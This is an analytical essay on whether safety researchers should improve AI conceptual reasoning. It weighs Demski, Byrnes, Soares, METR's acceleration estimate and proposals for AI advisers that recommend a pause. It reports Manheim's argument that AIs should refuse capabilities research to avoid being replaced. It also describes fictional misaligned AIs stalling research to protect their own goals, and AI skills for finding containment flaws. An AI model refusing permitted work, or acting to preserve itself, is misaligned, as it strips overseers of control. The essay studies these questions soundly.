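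Demski pictures AI's abilities as a patch spreading outwards from easy tasks to hard ones. If a system extrapolates badly, the patch has cliffs at its edge, where the system does one task very well but fails at a slightly different one. People test the tasks they can check, see excellent results and assume that the system is also competent past the edge. The AI may make the same mistake about itself. Better extrapolation turns the cliffs into gentle slopes, where declining performance gives warning before the system fails. Demski concedes that better extrapolation would probably also make the patch grow a lot faster. He compares this to the decision of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to teach people rationality. That decision may well have sped up AI overall, but without it there might be almost no field of AI safety.

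Another participant in the discussion, reconstructing Demski's argument, suggested that an intervention might bring safety-relevant abilities forward by three days for each day it brings dangerous ones forward. They reasoned that AI might get good enough at one complicated field to speed up safety research without being superhuman in all of them. Even a model that only generated new mathematical ideas for a researcher to sift might help. Demski didn't propose the three-to-one ratio himself, and no one supplied data for it or for Byrnes's one-to-one ratio.

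### The second bottleneck

Byrnes also argues that nothing would be lost by waiting. Superintelligence will have to be good at extrapolating to count as superintelligence, so ordinary AI research will produce this skill at some point, along with its harms and benefits, whether or not safety researchers work on it. On this view, they might as well work on something else until then.

Demski could answer that people would have longer to use the better AI if it came early. But Byrnes expects the interval between good extrapolation and superintelligence to be about the same length whenever it begins. An early start would lengthen it only if a second bottleneck were also holding superintelligence back. That bottleneck would have to exist today, ease over time, and have nothing to do with extrapolation.

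As a hypothetical example, suppose that good extrapolation would arrive in ten years if nobody hurried it, and superintelligence two years after that. If safety researchers bring the skill forward to year three, superintelligence arrives in year five, and people still get two years of better help. Now suppose that superintelligence also needs more computing power than anyone will have before year nine. People then get six years of better help. The early start still has a drawback, because superintelligence arrives in year nine instead of year twelve.

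Computing power is the main candidate because developers keep building more of it, and a sound theory of reasoning would not by itself produce any chips. Byrnes doesn't believe it is the bottleneck. He thinks the world already has far more computing power than superintelligence needs and lacks only the right methods. He adds that people who disagree with him would probably also say that more computing power is the only way to get better extrapolation, in which case better extrapolation and superintelligence would still arrive together. This last argument is weaker because Demski hopes to get better extrapolation from a new method, and someone could consistently think that such a method could work on existing hardware while superintelligence needs much more.

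Recent evidence is mixed on how far computing power limits AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A better method can evidently get much more out of a similar base model, as Byrnes would expect. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing power, so the comparison doesn't show that better methods alone are enough. Lorica also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If that happens, computing power will hold superintelligence back less, and developers may find the advance Demski hopes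 for without his help.

Memory is another possible bottleneck. In early 2026 Seth Herd, who has a background in the neuroscience of decision-making, took up Demski's theme in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (Herd, 2026). He suggests that language models fall short of people partly because they are bad at managing and checking their own thinking, and partly because they don't keep learning from what they do. If superintelligence needs continual learning and developers are slow to supply it, better self-checking could come early and stay useful for a while. But Herd isn't sure that continual learning is necessary even for human-level AI, and he thinks the two abilities strengthen each other. Byrnes would probably count both as parts of understanding a complicated situation.

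### What each side has to assume

Even if Byrnes is right about the interval before superintelligence, waiting does no harm only if nothing irreversible happens before better reasoning arrives. In World A the fatal choice comes earlier, when developers adopt GPT-7's safety measures and build on them. An AI that could have found the flaws in those measures is of little use if it appears after everyone has committed to them. Byrnes's argument therefore also depends on ordinary research producing better reasoning before people make decisions of that kind. Research may not do so in time if AI can get a long way on tasks with quick feedback.

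He has an answer to this too, if he agrees with the comment that equates slop with weakness. According to that comment, people will be able to build superintelligence before they know how to align it, because building it allows trial and error. Whether early AI fails to close that gap because it produces slop, is misaligned or says "I don't know", someone would build superintelligence anyway.

Demski accepts that this is a serious point. His case depends on an honest "I don't know" being much better than a convincing wrong answer, and it is better only if someone acts on it. A developer who hears that no safe method is known might slow down, ask for help or try a different design. Demski agrees that if the leading developers don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed, sharing almost any insight into capabilities with them is a bad idea. So his argument applies only to developers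 who would race whatever safety researchers do but would still listen to their AI. Such developers may well exist, since people can race because they fear their rivals and still not want to die, but there are fewer of them than the teenager analogy suggests.

His argument also depends on scheming being the smaller danger in the near term, and he adds that the work must not dramatically increase that danger. williawa thinks better conceptual reasoning would dramatically increase it. Herd, who leans towards Demski's view, grants that a misaligned system that was better at checking itself would be more competently misaligned.

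### What has changed since early 2025

The models that exasperated Demski are now old. During 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and proof checkers accepted computer-readable versions of some of these proofs. *Fast math/slow math* (Antieau 2026), a mathematician's essay on colleagues' unease about this, grants that language models can produce mathematical statements and proofs, some of them certainly interesting. Demski said in 2025 that if a model's proofs became too subtle for him to check, he would ask for a machine-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model couldn't provide one. In mathematics, models have now passed that test on problems much harder than his.

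This removes part of Demski's complaint. One thing he wanted from AI was help with the theory of when one agent can justifiably trust another, and he thought models could already have helped if they had stopped inventing fake proofs. A researcher in that field can now have a model attempt proofs and use a checker to reject the bad ones. But someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether their assumptions would hold for a real AI. Demski thinks alignment needs both kinds of work, and he compares AI's mathematical help to robots that do the heavy lifting on a job.

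The proofs also bear on Demski's dispute with Byrnes. If slop came only from a lack of capability, models strong enough to settle famous problems should have mostly stopped producing it. If Demski is right, they should be excellent where feedback is good and much less reliable elsewhere, which is closer to what METR found about agents' judgment in early 2026. This supports Demski only modestly, because a proof checker catches errors whether or not the model has become more honest, and the gap between the two kinds of task might still close as models improve.

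The evidence on whether models know the limits of their knowledge is less encouraging, though much of it concerns models from 2025. Herd cites AbstentionBench, a test Kirichenko and colleagues built from questions that have no answer or leave out something essential. Models trained to reason were often worse than other models at declining to answer or asking for clarification. In several cases they expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a confident answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* similarly reports that models, like people, usually give higher confidence ratings to correct answers, but that they are overconfident and fail to communicate some of their uncertainty. If so, part of the remedy may be to train models to report doubts they already register. This seems less likely to increase their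 capabilities than teaching them to understand more would.

Herd also describes a study by Kargupta and colleagues (2025) that compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. As problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of strategies when they should have widened it, and they often rechecked what they had already verified. When the researchers prompted the models to use the kind of thinking that had helped most on a task, some improved substantially, but they got worse almost as often.

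A commenter on Herd's essay expected better self-checking to reduce slop greatly in coding but only slightly in conversation, where training often rewards a model for pleasing the user. Herd agreed that the incentive for sycophancy would remain, but thought many of the skills would carry over from one kind of task to the other. Asking an AI whether a plan for aligning superintelligence will work is more like conversation than coding, because no test can show that the answer is wrong and the people asking may badly want to hear yes.

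## The case for holding back, and how much time is at stake

The two arguments so far are that more help with safety research, or fewer convincing errors, would make up for the risk that dangerous AI arrives sooner. People who would hold back think these benefits are too small to justify the risks. One concern is scheming, which williawa stresses and which the Redwood team itself ranks above any loss of time. The other is the lost time, which matters even if the models turn out to be trustworthy.

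### Work that has to happen in sequence

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, objected to a defence he occasionally heard from other researchers. They admitted that their work advanced capabilities but said it was good on balance because it advanced alignment more. Soares thought they were wrong to treat every year of alignment research as interchangeable, and that most such work therefore did more harm than good.

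He illustrated this with made-up numbers. Aligning an AI with general human-level ability takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years from start to finish, and extra staff can't shorten them. If the AI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time. If someone brings it forward by two years, none of the four projects finishes in time, even if the work that brought it forward also completed the other 900 person-years.

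The slow projects Soares has in mind depend on finding the right concepts. He thinks it would be hard to get something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without a researcher withdrawing for several years to rethink the basics. He also argues that technical fields tend to form around subtly bad ideas, and that it often takes a new generation to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough. By contrast, many people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time. Soares imagines a capabilities researcher who predicts that talent and money will flow into alignment once danger is near. He replies that even if this happens, the extra researchers won't give the slow projects more time.

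Losing two years changes the outcome in this example because the deadline falls one year after the slow projects finish. With 40 years to go, the projects would finish even after losing two, and with 20 they would fail anyway. Nobody knows when the AI will arrive, but if it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 15 and 35 years from now, the slow projects have a 50 percent chance of finishing. Moving the whole range two years closer cuts that chance to 40 percent.

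AI labour complicates the argument further. At thirty times human speed, the figure Redwood Research uses, an AI could do 25 years of unbroken thinking in ten months, so AIs could finish Soares's slow projects much sooner than people could. But the AI would have to be good at building concepts, the skill that supporters of epistemic work want to bring forward, so his argument could even become a reason to do that work. Faster thinking would not speed up a legislature that takes a year to pass a law, or shorten the time people need to understand a new theory well enough to rely on it.

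Soares makes an exception for some theoretical research on agents and optimisation, even though it might also advance capabilities, because more of that work has to happen in sequence and he expects the people who do it to be more careful about publishing. *Request*, a later appeal to stop advancing AI capabilities, likewise addresses people who push the frontier for its own sake, and distinguishes them from people whose alignment research does so as a side effect they regret.

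### Whether seeing AI sooner makes the remaining years more useful

A post from the same period, *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, defends nearly the opposite view. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because so much depended on what advanced AI would be like. The author points out that Redwood Research's experiments on language models would have been impossible before the rise of deep learning. If people delay capabilities research until computing power is much more plentiful, capabilities may then advance quickly and leave little time to study the results. Doing the research early would give alignment researchers more time to work with real systems.

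A reader framed this as a choice between two hypothetical futures. In the first, researchers have ten years, but they can study the kind of AI that will become dangerous only during the last two. In the second, they have six years and can study it throughout. If a year of work with that AI is worth *v* years without it, the first future offers the equivalent of 8 + 2*v* years of work without it, and the second offers 6*v*. The second future is better if *v* is more than two.

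This reasoning supports speeding up only while the right kind of AI is still missing. If researchers can study it from the start in both futures, ten years of study is better than six. Another reader said in the same discussion that there was already plenty to do with language models without further advances, and there is much more to do with the models of 2026. A reader also raised the hibernation objection from the debate about slop, which applies unless earlier research makes AI development more gradual. That reader doubted it would do so appreciably.

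### Projects that need calendar time

*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, applies the concern about time to current proposals. Its author recalls the idea of a "force-multiplier", someone who achieves more by earning enough to pay ten charity workers than by becoming one. Anything that brings recursive self-improvement closer has the opposite effect, since it leaves many projects with less time. If 600 people (an invented figure) work on such projects and each loses one month, together they lose 50 person-years.

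The essay's examples include campaigning for a pause, raising money for a promising alignment technique, and developing technology to verify how others use their computing power. A treaty that depended on such technology would need the months it takes to develop it, plus more time. Legislation also takes time, because lawmakers have to hold hearings and votes however quickly someone drafts the bill.

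One reader objected that the essay left out AI labour, since AI that is better at safety research would do more of it before it is too late. The author replied that smarter AI would add little to much of the work they find most exciting. They argued, for example, that getting the AI of six months from now today would not make it much easier for safety advocates in Congress to pass bills, but would help AI companies a lot. This seems right about votes but less clearly so about research and drafting, which also take up advocates' time.

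The author would prefer researchers to work on alignment directly. They could study midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning, or try to stop models from noticing when someone is testing them. The author thinks this work would be as productive as improving conceptual reasoning and less risky. It also addresses trust in the models, and the author expects a lack of trust to delay a handover to AI for longer than any lack of skill. The author isn't confident that accelerating these capabilities does harm on balance, but calls it a bad bet because it takes on risk that other promising work avoids.

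Caspar Oesterheld, who worked on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, replied that the same complaint applies to almost any alignment project. Companies also learn how training works from experiments on alignment training, for instance. The essay cites training on human feedback, which researchers developed to align models and which made them more capable in general. Oesterheld accepts that faster AI progress is bad, but he thinks the essay compares this harm with the benefits too briefly to support a firm conclusion. He is right that naming a less risky alternative doesn't settle the matter. Still, if two projects would probably bring similar benefits, the one that loses less time is better, and he doesn't show that work on conceptual reasoning would bring more.

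### Three claims that sit badly together

The essay also accuses supporters of inconsistency. In the author's experience, they can be confident that improving messy conceptual reasoning is tractable and that companies are ignoring it. But when asked about side effects, they say that pushing the frontier of AI is very hard because companies have spent billions on it and already found the easy improvements. If conceptual reasoning overlaps with general capability, an easy improvement in one should be an easy improvement in the other. A supporter would then have to give up one of three claims: that the work is tractable, that it overlaps with general capability, or that companies have already made the easy gains. The author thinks the overlap is the natural claim to drop, but doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds of skill.

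Oesterheld sees no conflict, because skills can overlap in part. He imagines being one of the few living speakers of Ainu, an indigenous language of northern Japan, and wanting models to debate ethics in it. This takes many of the same skills as debating ethics in English, which companies have already worked on, but it also takes knowledge of Ainu, which they have neglected. He could therefore make models much better at debating in Ainu without making them noticeably better at debating in English. All three claims would be true of this project, since companies have already found the easy gains in the shared skills but not in Ainu.

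The example shows that the three claims are consistent, but not that philosophy is like Ainu. A model can reason well without knowing a particular language. But if models lack something like judgment in philosophy, supplying it could help them in many other fields. Oesterheld reports that it is often easy to improve models greatly on narrow philosophical tasks, sometimes just by changing the prompt. That supports his claim that the work is tractable. But when a prompt is enough, the model probably had most of the ability already, and users could bring it out without a research programme.

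The charge is stronger against new training methods. A method for teaching models to reason well without reliable feedback would be valuable in nearly every field, and companies would adopt it. Oesterheld doesn't think new general-purpose techniques are the most useful thing for his group to develop, because he accepts that techniques generalise by default and thinks someone else would find a generally useful one anyway.

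### What outsiders add to what companies already do

That second reason is part of a broader argument about opportunity cost, the value of what else a researcher could have done with the time. AI companies train general skills such as AI research directly and with enormous resources, so a safety researcher who works on the same skills will achieve very little and will barely bring danger forward. Oesterheld considers the wasted effort a much stronger objection to such work than the harm. In an older debate about safety work inside AI companies, another participant guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Over two years, 1 percent is about a week.

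A small group can make a large difference in areas where companies make little effort, and Oesterheld hopes that philosophy is one of them. But he has a more serious worry about skills that would help an AI seize power, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it. Because no company is trying to teach these skills, researchers who improved them by accident could have a large effect.

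Soares made a related but more cautious argument in 2022. He wrote that unusual research is less likely to hasten AI, but if it does, it may hasten it by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea, whereas someone else would soon have made a mainstream advance anyway. Work in a neglected area is therefore less likely to be wasted, but that doesn't make it safe.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Soares's post, is that most of the ways research might help alignment more than capabilities lie in the future. People can therefore argue for either conclusion, and they will tend to choose the one that favours their own work. An explicit calculation can't remove that bias, but it shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

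### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Without any special effort, AI becomes useful for alignment research in month 18 and dangerous in month 24, so researchers have six months of AI help. The two cases below use the three-to-one and one-to-one ratios from the dispute over slop. Nobody had data for either ratio.

In the first case, work on conceptual reasoning makes useful help arrive three months earlier, in month 15, and danger one month earlier, in month 23. The assisted period grows from six months to eight. In the second case, both arrive one month earlier, in months 17 and 23. The assisted period is still six months, but researchers lose one month of unaided work.

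If an assisted month is worth *k* unassisted ones, researchers get 18 + 6*k* months' worth of work done without the special effort. In the first case they get 15 + 8*k*, a change of 2*k* − 3, which is a gain if *k* is above 1.5. They gain the equivalent of three months if AI triples what they achieve in a month, but lose half a month if it adds only a quarter. In the second case they get 17 + 6*k*, so they lose one month however much AI helps.

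More generally, bringing help forward by *s* months and danger by *d* months changes the total by *k*(*s* − *d*) − *s*. For work that AI can't speed up, *k* is 1 and the formula reduces to −*d*. A treaty or law that has to move at calendar speed therefore loses a month in both cases. If that month is worth *c* months of unassisted research, the net change in the first case is 2*k* − 3 − *c*. When *k* is 3, the project is worthwhile only if *c* is below 3. People who put most of their hope in treaties will set *c* much higher than people who expect AI to solve alignment, so the two groups can disagree about the project even if they agree on every technical question.

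The formula leaves out two things that matter to the debate. It treats all months as interchangeable, the assumption Soares rejected. If a crucial project takes 23 and a half months in sequence and AI can't help with it, it gets finished in both cases, whatever *k* is. The formula also keeps *k* fixed, although better conceptual reasoning might make AI's help better as well as earlier. If *k* rose from 3 to 3.5 in the second case, the total would rise from 36 months of work to 38, even though danger arrived a month sooner. Demski's case for reducing convincing errors relies on this kind of improvement.

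Companies' own efforts shrink these effects. If a company would have produced 80 percent of an improvement anyway, outsiders can take credit or blame for only the remaining 20 percent. The table applies this to the first case.

| What companies would have done anyway | Help comes earlier by | Danger comes earlier by | Change in research done | Worth it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months | 1 month | 2*k* − 3 | *k* is above 1.5 |
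| 80 percent of both | 0.6 months | 0.2 months | 0.4*k* − 0.6 | *k* is above 1.5 |
| 80 percent of the harm only | 3 months | 0.2 months | 2.8*k* − 3 | *k* is above about 1.07 |
| 80 percent of the benefit only | 0.6 months | 1 month | −0.4*k* − 0.6 | never |

When companies duplicate a project's benefit and harm equally, the project matters a fifth as much, but whether it is worth doing doesn't change. The fact that companies already push general capability hard therefore justifies a project only if they would have produced most of the harm anyway and little of the benefit.

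Oesterheld has good grounds for the first half of that condition, since companies openly pursue AI that can do AI research. The second half is less certain. Models' scores on his team's index have been rising without a special effort. He also says that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with experimental alignment work than the older Opus 4.1, and infers that fairly ordinary development could bring a similar improvement in conceptual work. A sceptic could take this as a sign that companies will make that improvement themselves. The LessWrong essay similarly predicts that skill at alignment research will probably emerge as models become more capable. If so, the situation may be closer to the second row of the table, or even the fourth, than to the third.

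### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

How many months remain depends mostly on the companies. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine how much AI was accelerating its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

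METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is roughly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year.

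Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If that is right and the pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change.

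Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers, so it thought that publishing the full safety assessment would have had a capabilities externality.

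The estimate matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the relevant threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's published risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In an unpublished version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, and METR calculated from the numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

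METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes, so Anthropic could meet it before the pace had actually doubled.

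The threshold concerns overall progress, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The two may differ in exactly the areas that involve conceptual reasoning. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

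Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly finds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the hope that a shortage of something else will delay superintelligence while people make use of better reasoning. But METR studied the pace of research at one company, not everything that superintelligence requires.

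In the worked example, doubling the pace from the start would bring useful help in month 9 and danger in month 12. The assisted period would shrink from six months to three, and treaties and legislation would lose a year. That is much more than the one month that work on conceptual reasoning was supposed to take from them. At the new pace, it would take only about half a month, since a given amount of progress takes half as long.

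If only well-specified skills speed up, the result is worse. AI becomes dangerous in month 12 but can't give useful conceptual help until month 18, so researchers get no period of assistance before the danger. This gives supporters of conceptual reasoning a stronger reason to work on it, but also makes their task much harder. For researchers to benefit, they would have to bring that help forward by more than six months, plus any further time by which the danger moves earlier.

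The side effect might also grow. When AI does much of the research, a model that is slightly better at choosing research directions speeds up work on its successor, so an initial speedup of a week could grow to several weeks. How much this matters depends on whether better conceptual reasoning helps with AI research. Even if it does, a few safety researchers who hold back can delay AI progress only by as much as their own work would have sped it up. The companies would have to slow down, or governments would have to make them, to recover the year that a doubled pace takes away from work on treaties and legislation.

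## The case for AI competent enough to advise a pause

Wei Dai hopes that AI of roughly human ability could help people arrange such a slowdown. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* proposes that the AI might realise it isn't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to safely pursue recursive self-improvement. It could then argue the point with people, advise them, and work with them on a global pause.

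Dai's main hope had previously been to make AI good at philosophy, so that aligned AI would want to help align its successors and guide people through the rest of the transition. He thinks that AI will be too incompetent at philosophy to do this by default, and that fixing this may be too hard. The new plan is less ambitious because an AI can advise a pause if it notices that nobody has solved the problem of aligning a superintelligence, even if it can't solve the problem itself.

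### Why strategy may be easier to teach

Dai expects strategy to be easier to train than philosophy because success is easier to define and developers can build on simpler kinds of strategy. Most people would agree that a good strategy is one that gets you what you want, even if they can't tell in advance which one will. Philosophers agree less about what would make a moral theory correct. A developer could also start with choices that show results within hours, such as which experiment to run next, and hope that the skill transfers to harder kinds of strategy.

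Some evidence comes from the lower end of that range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test built on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. Each model received only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and those of its best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

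This kind of judgment is evidently improving, but it is still far from the judgment needed to decide whether to build superintelligence. A judge can look up how a research session ended, but nobody will be able to look up the outcome of a decision that people make only once. Teaching strategy from the bottom up could also speed up the process that the finished adviser would warn against, because the early lessons include choosing good experiments, which is part of AI research.

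### Advising and refusing

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, written largely for near-future AI systems to read, David Manheim had made a more direct proposal, that an AI should refuse any research that isn't clearly for safety. He argues that an AI which builds more capable AI is building its replacement rather than improving itself. The replacement's goals probably won't match its own, and the company will then discard the older AI. Self-directed research requires some grasp of incentives, so an AI that can do it should also see that this work is self-defeating.

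Dai sees two problems with this. The AI may not be strategically competent enough to refuse, just as many people who work on AI capabilities don't. And an AI that won't do what its developer intends is misaligned in a way that companies could probably correct with standard methods. Manheim admits that companies could keep trying until a model complied, or punish it for refusing. A reader of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* added that an irresponsible developer could keep reluctant models productive by using safety research methods for catching AI that deliberately does poor work.

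An AI adviser can obediently do the research it is told to do and still say no when someone asks whether the research should continue. That answer isn't disobedience, so a company that trains against disobedience has no need to change it, though it may have other reasons to. One commenter on Dai's essay worried that developers would use reinforcement learning to bias models against accurate assessments of the risk, and would succeed. A company would probably find biasing a model this way harder to justify to its staff than fixing one that ignores instructions, which gives Dai's version some advantage.

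Goldhaber noticed that Anthropic had raised the possibility of models wise enough not to attempt recursive self-improvement. He seems to have meant a sentence in *When AI builds itself* about a scenario where AI systems build their own successors. In that scenario, the models might be aligned and inventive enough to solve alignment, or "sufficiently wise to halt development if not". Anthropic then describes how small misalignments could instead compound over generations until people lose control. The remark describes a possible outcome more than a plan. It is closer to Manheim's idea than to Dai's, because the models themselves halt development. A company relying on this would have to let its models overrule it.

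### What has to be aligned first

A misaligned AI could also see the danger of building something smarter than itself. A reader of Manheim's essay recalled a tabletop exercise, a game in which people act out a future crisis. The AIs in it were all misaligned, and they refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the result. A commenter gave Dai another example from AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the near future. In one branch, a system called Agent-4 holds back research that could be used to replace it until it has worked out how to align a successor to itself. These examples are fictional, so they show only what thoughtful people find plausible. But in both, the AI has the insight Dai wants and uses it to protect its own goals.

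This is why Dai's plan needs near-human AI, though not superintelligence, to be aligned already. A pause arranged by Agent-4 would end when its successor was safe for Agent-4. Another commenter expected that if AIs refuse to improve themselves before solving alignment, they will mostly succeed because they have taken over, and that they may then be too weak to show people much mercy.

Suppose that making near-human AI better at strategy lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points if the AI is aligned and raises it by *b* points if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the AI is aligned, the work is worthwhile when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently when *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). If, for illustration, *a* is 10 and *b* is 30, *p* has to be above 75 percent. If *a* is only 2 because hardly anyone would act on the advice, *p* has to be above about 94 percent. Doubts about whether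 people would listen are therefore also a reason to demand stronger evidence of alignment. williawa, who thinks current models are already somewhat misaligned, would presumably say that developers are well short of either figure.

### Advisers that everyone trusts

Goldhaber cares less about how clever the advisers are than about whether people can rightly trust them. He wants them to have "shared epistemics", a common foundation that lets advisers and people trust one another's reasoning. In one of his two scenarios, everyone in the world has such an adviser. The advisers tell people that most of them stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and that everyone else is probably hearing the same thing. Once people know that others also understand this, a large majority openly opposes the race. In his other scenario, the advisers serve governments, each of which has reasons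 to sabotage a rival's AI before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Good advice helps all the governments understand their situation, make fewer dangerous mistakes about each other, and learn what hardware and institutions could verify an agreement.

Goldhaber insists that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy, because people would stop trusting advisers whose answers had been decided in advance. This is awkward for Dai, who presents a pause as a way of winning. Anyone who follows his plan has to accept that a competent AI might advise against a pause, and convince governments and companies that this was always possible.

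Goldhaber has also described three ways the advisers' reasoning could go wrong. Developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models have about AI development. Models may flatter their users, when they should act more like doctors, who serve a patient's health even against the patient's wishes and also have duties to the public. And different systems may give conflicting advice, so some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead. Goldhaber says this would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

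A small game with made-up payoffs shows what he means. Two developers each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 1. A developer who races alone wins a prize worth 2, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning it. Any race has probability *r* of ending in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing.

| One developer's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
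|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | 0 |
| Race | 2(1 − *r*) | 1 − *r* |

If both developers think *r* is 70 percent, racing against a rival who pauses is worth 0.6, so each would rather pause as long as the other does. This is a stag hunt. If both think *r* is 20 percent, racing is worth 1.6 against a rival who pauses and 0.8 against one who races, so each races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither raced. If one developer's adviser estimates *r* at 70 percent and the other's estimates it at 20 percent, the less worried developer races. The more worried one can predict this and races too, because even by its own estimate racing is worth 0.3, while pausing alone is worth nothing.

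### Knowing the danger and being unable to stop

The game also shows that good advice might achieve little. If the true risk is 20 percent, perfect advisers will report 20 percent and both developers will race unless something outside the game prevents them. Even at 70 percent, neither will pause without some assurance that the other will too. A commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* similarly argued that plenty of people are already strategically competent enough to realise that building superintelligence now isn't a good idea, but they can't coordinate the world.

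Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Dai's adviser would clearly improve risk evaluation, but it would help with restraint only if it also made agreement easier.

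Anthropic's position resembles that of a player in a stag hunt. It thinks slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and it expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it also points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. An AI might help design a way to verify compliance, but governments and companies would still have to agree to it and install it.

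Supporters have two replies to the coordination objection. The first, which the same commenter acknowledged, is that AI systems will eventually have much more influence over the world than today's worried experts do. The second is that there may be cooperative strategies nobody has thought of, which an impartial system could recommend to all sides at once. Another commenter had once feared that no such strategies exist but was now hopeful. Supporters give no example for either reply, so for now this objection seems to me the strongest one against Dai's proposal.

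### Does better assessment favour a pause?

AI companies could use the same skills to argue against a pause. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* makes this objection, noting that companies will have the most computing power and the strongest models, some of which they may never release. If AI becomes good at lobbying, these companies will probably be the most effective lobbyists.

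In the discussion of that essay, Oesterheld answers that he would instead make AI good at assessing whether there should be a pause and whether AI threatens human survival, which he thinks would "asymmetrically benefit whoever is right". He is much less sure about a dataset designed to make models better at lobbying for a pause, though his view would depend on the content. He thinks most pages on the campaign site pause.ai would be great to train on because they make substantive arguments, but that material with a more psychological approach would be risky.

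The distinction is a good one, but the asymmetry only helps if people see the assessments. A company can keep its best model's advice to pause secret, and a model that can identify the strongest arguments can also leave them out. For an independent assessment, outsiders would need a model nearly as good from a developer that hadn't biased it. A reader of Manheim's essay found it hard to imagine companies listening even to their own automated researchers. The most convincing arguments might be hard to follow, everyone involved would badly want to continue, and managers would press researchers to train the model not to object.

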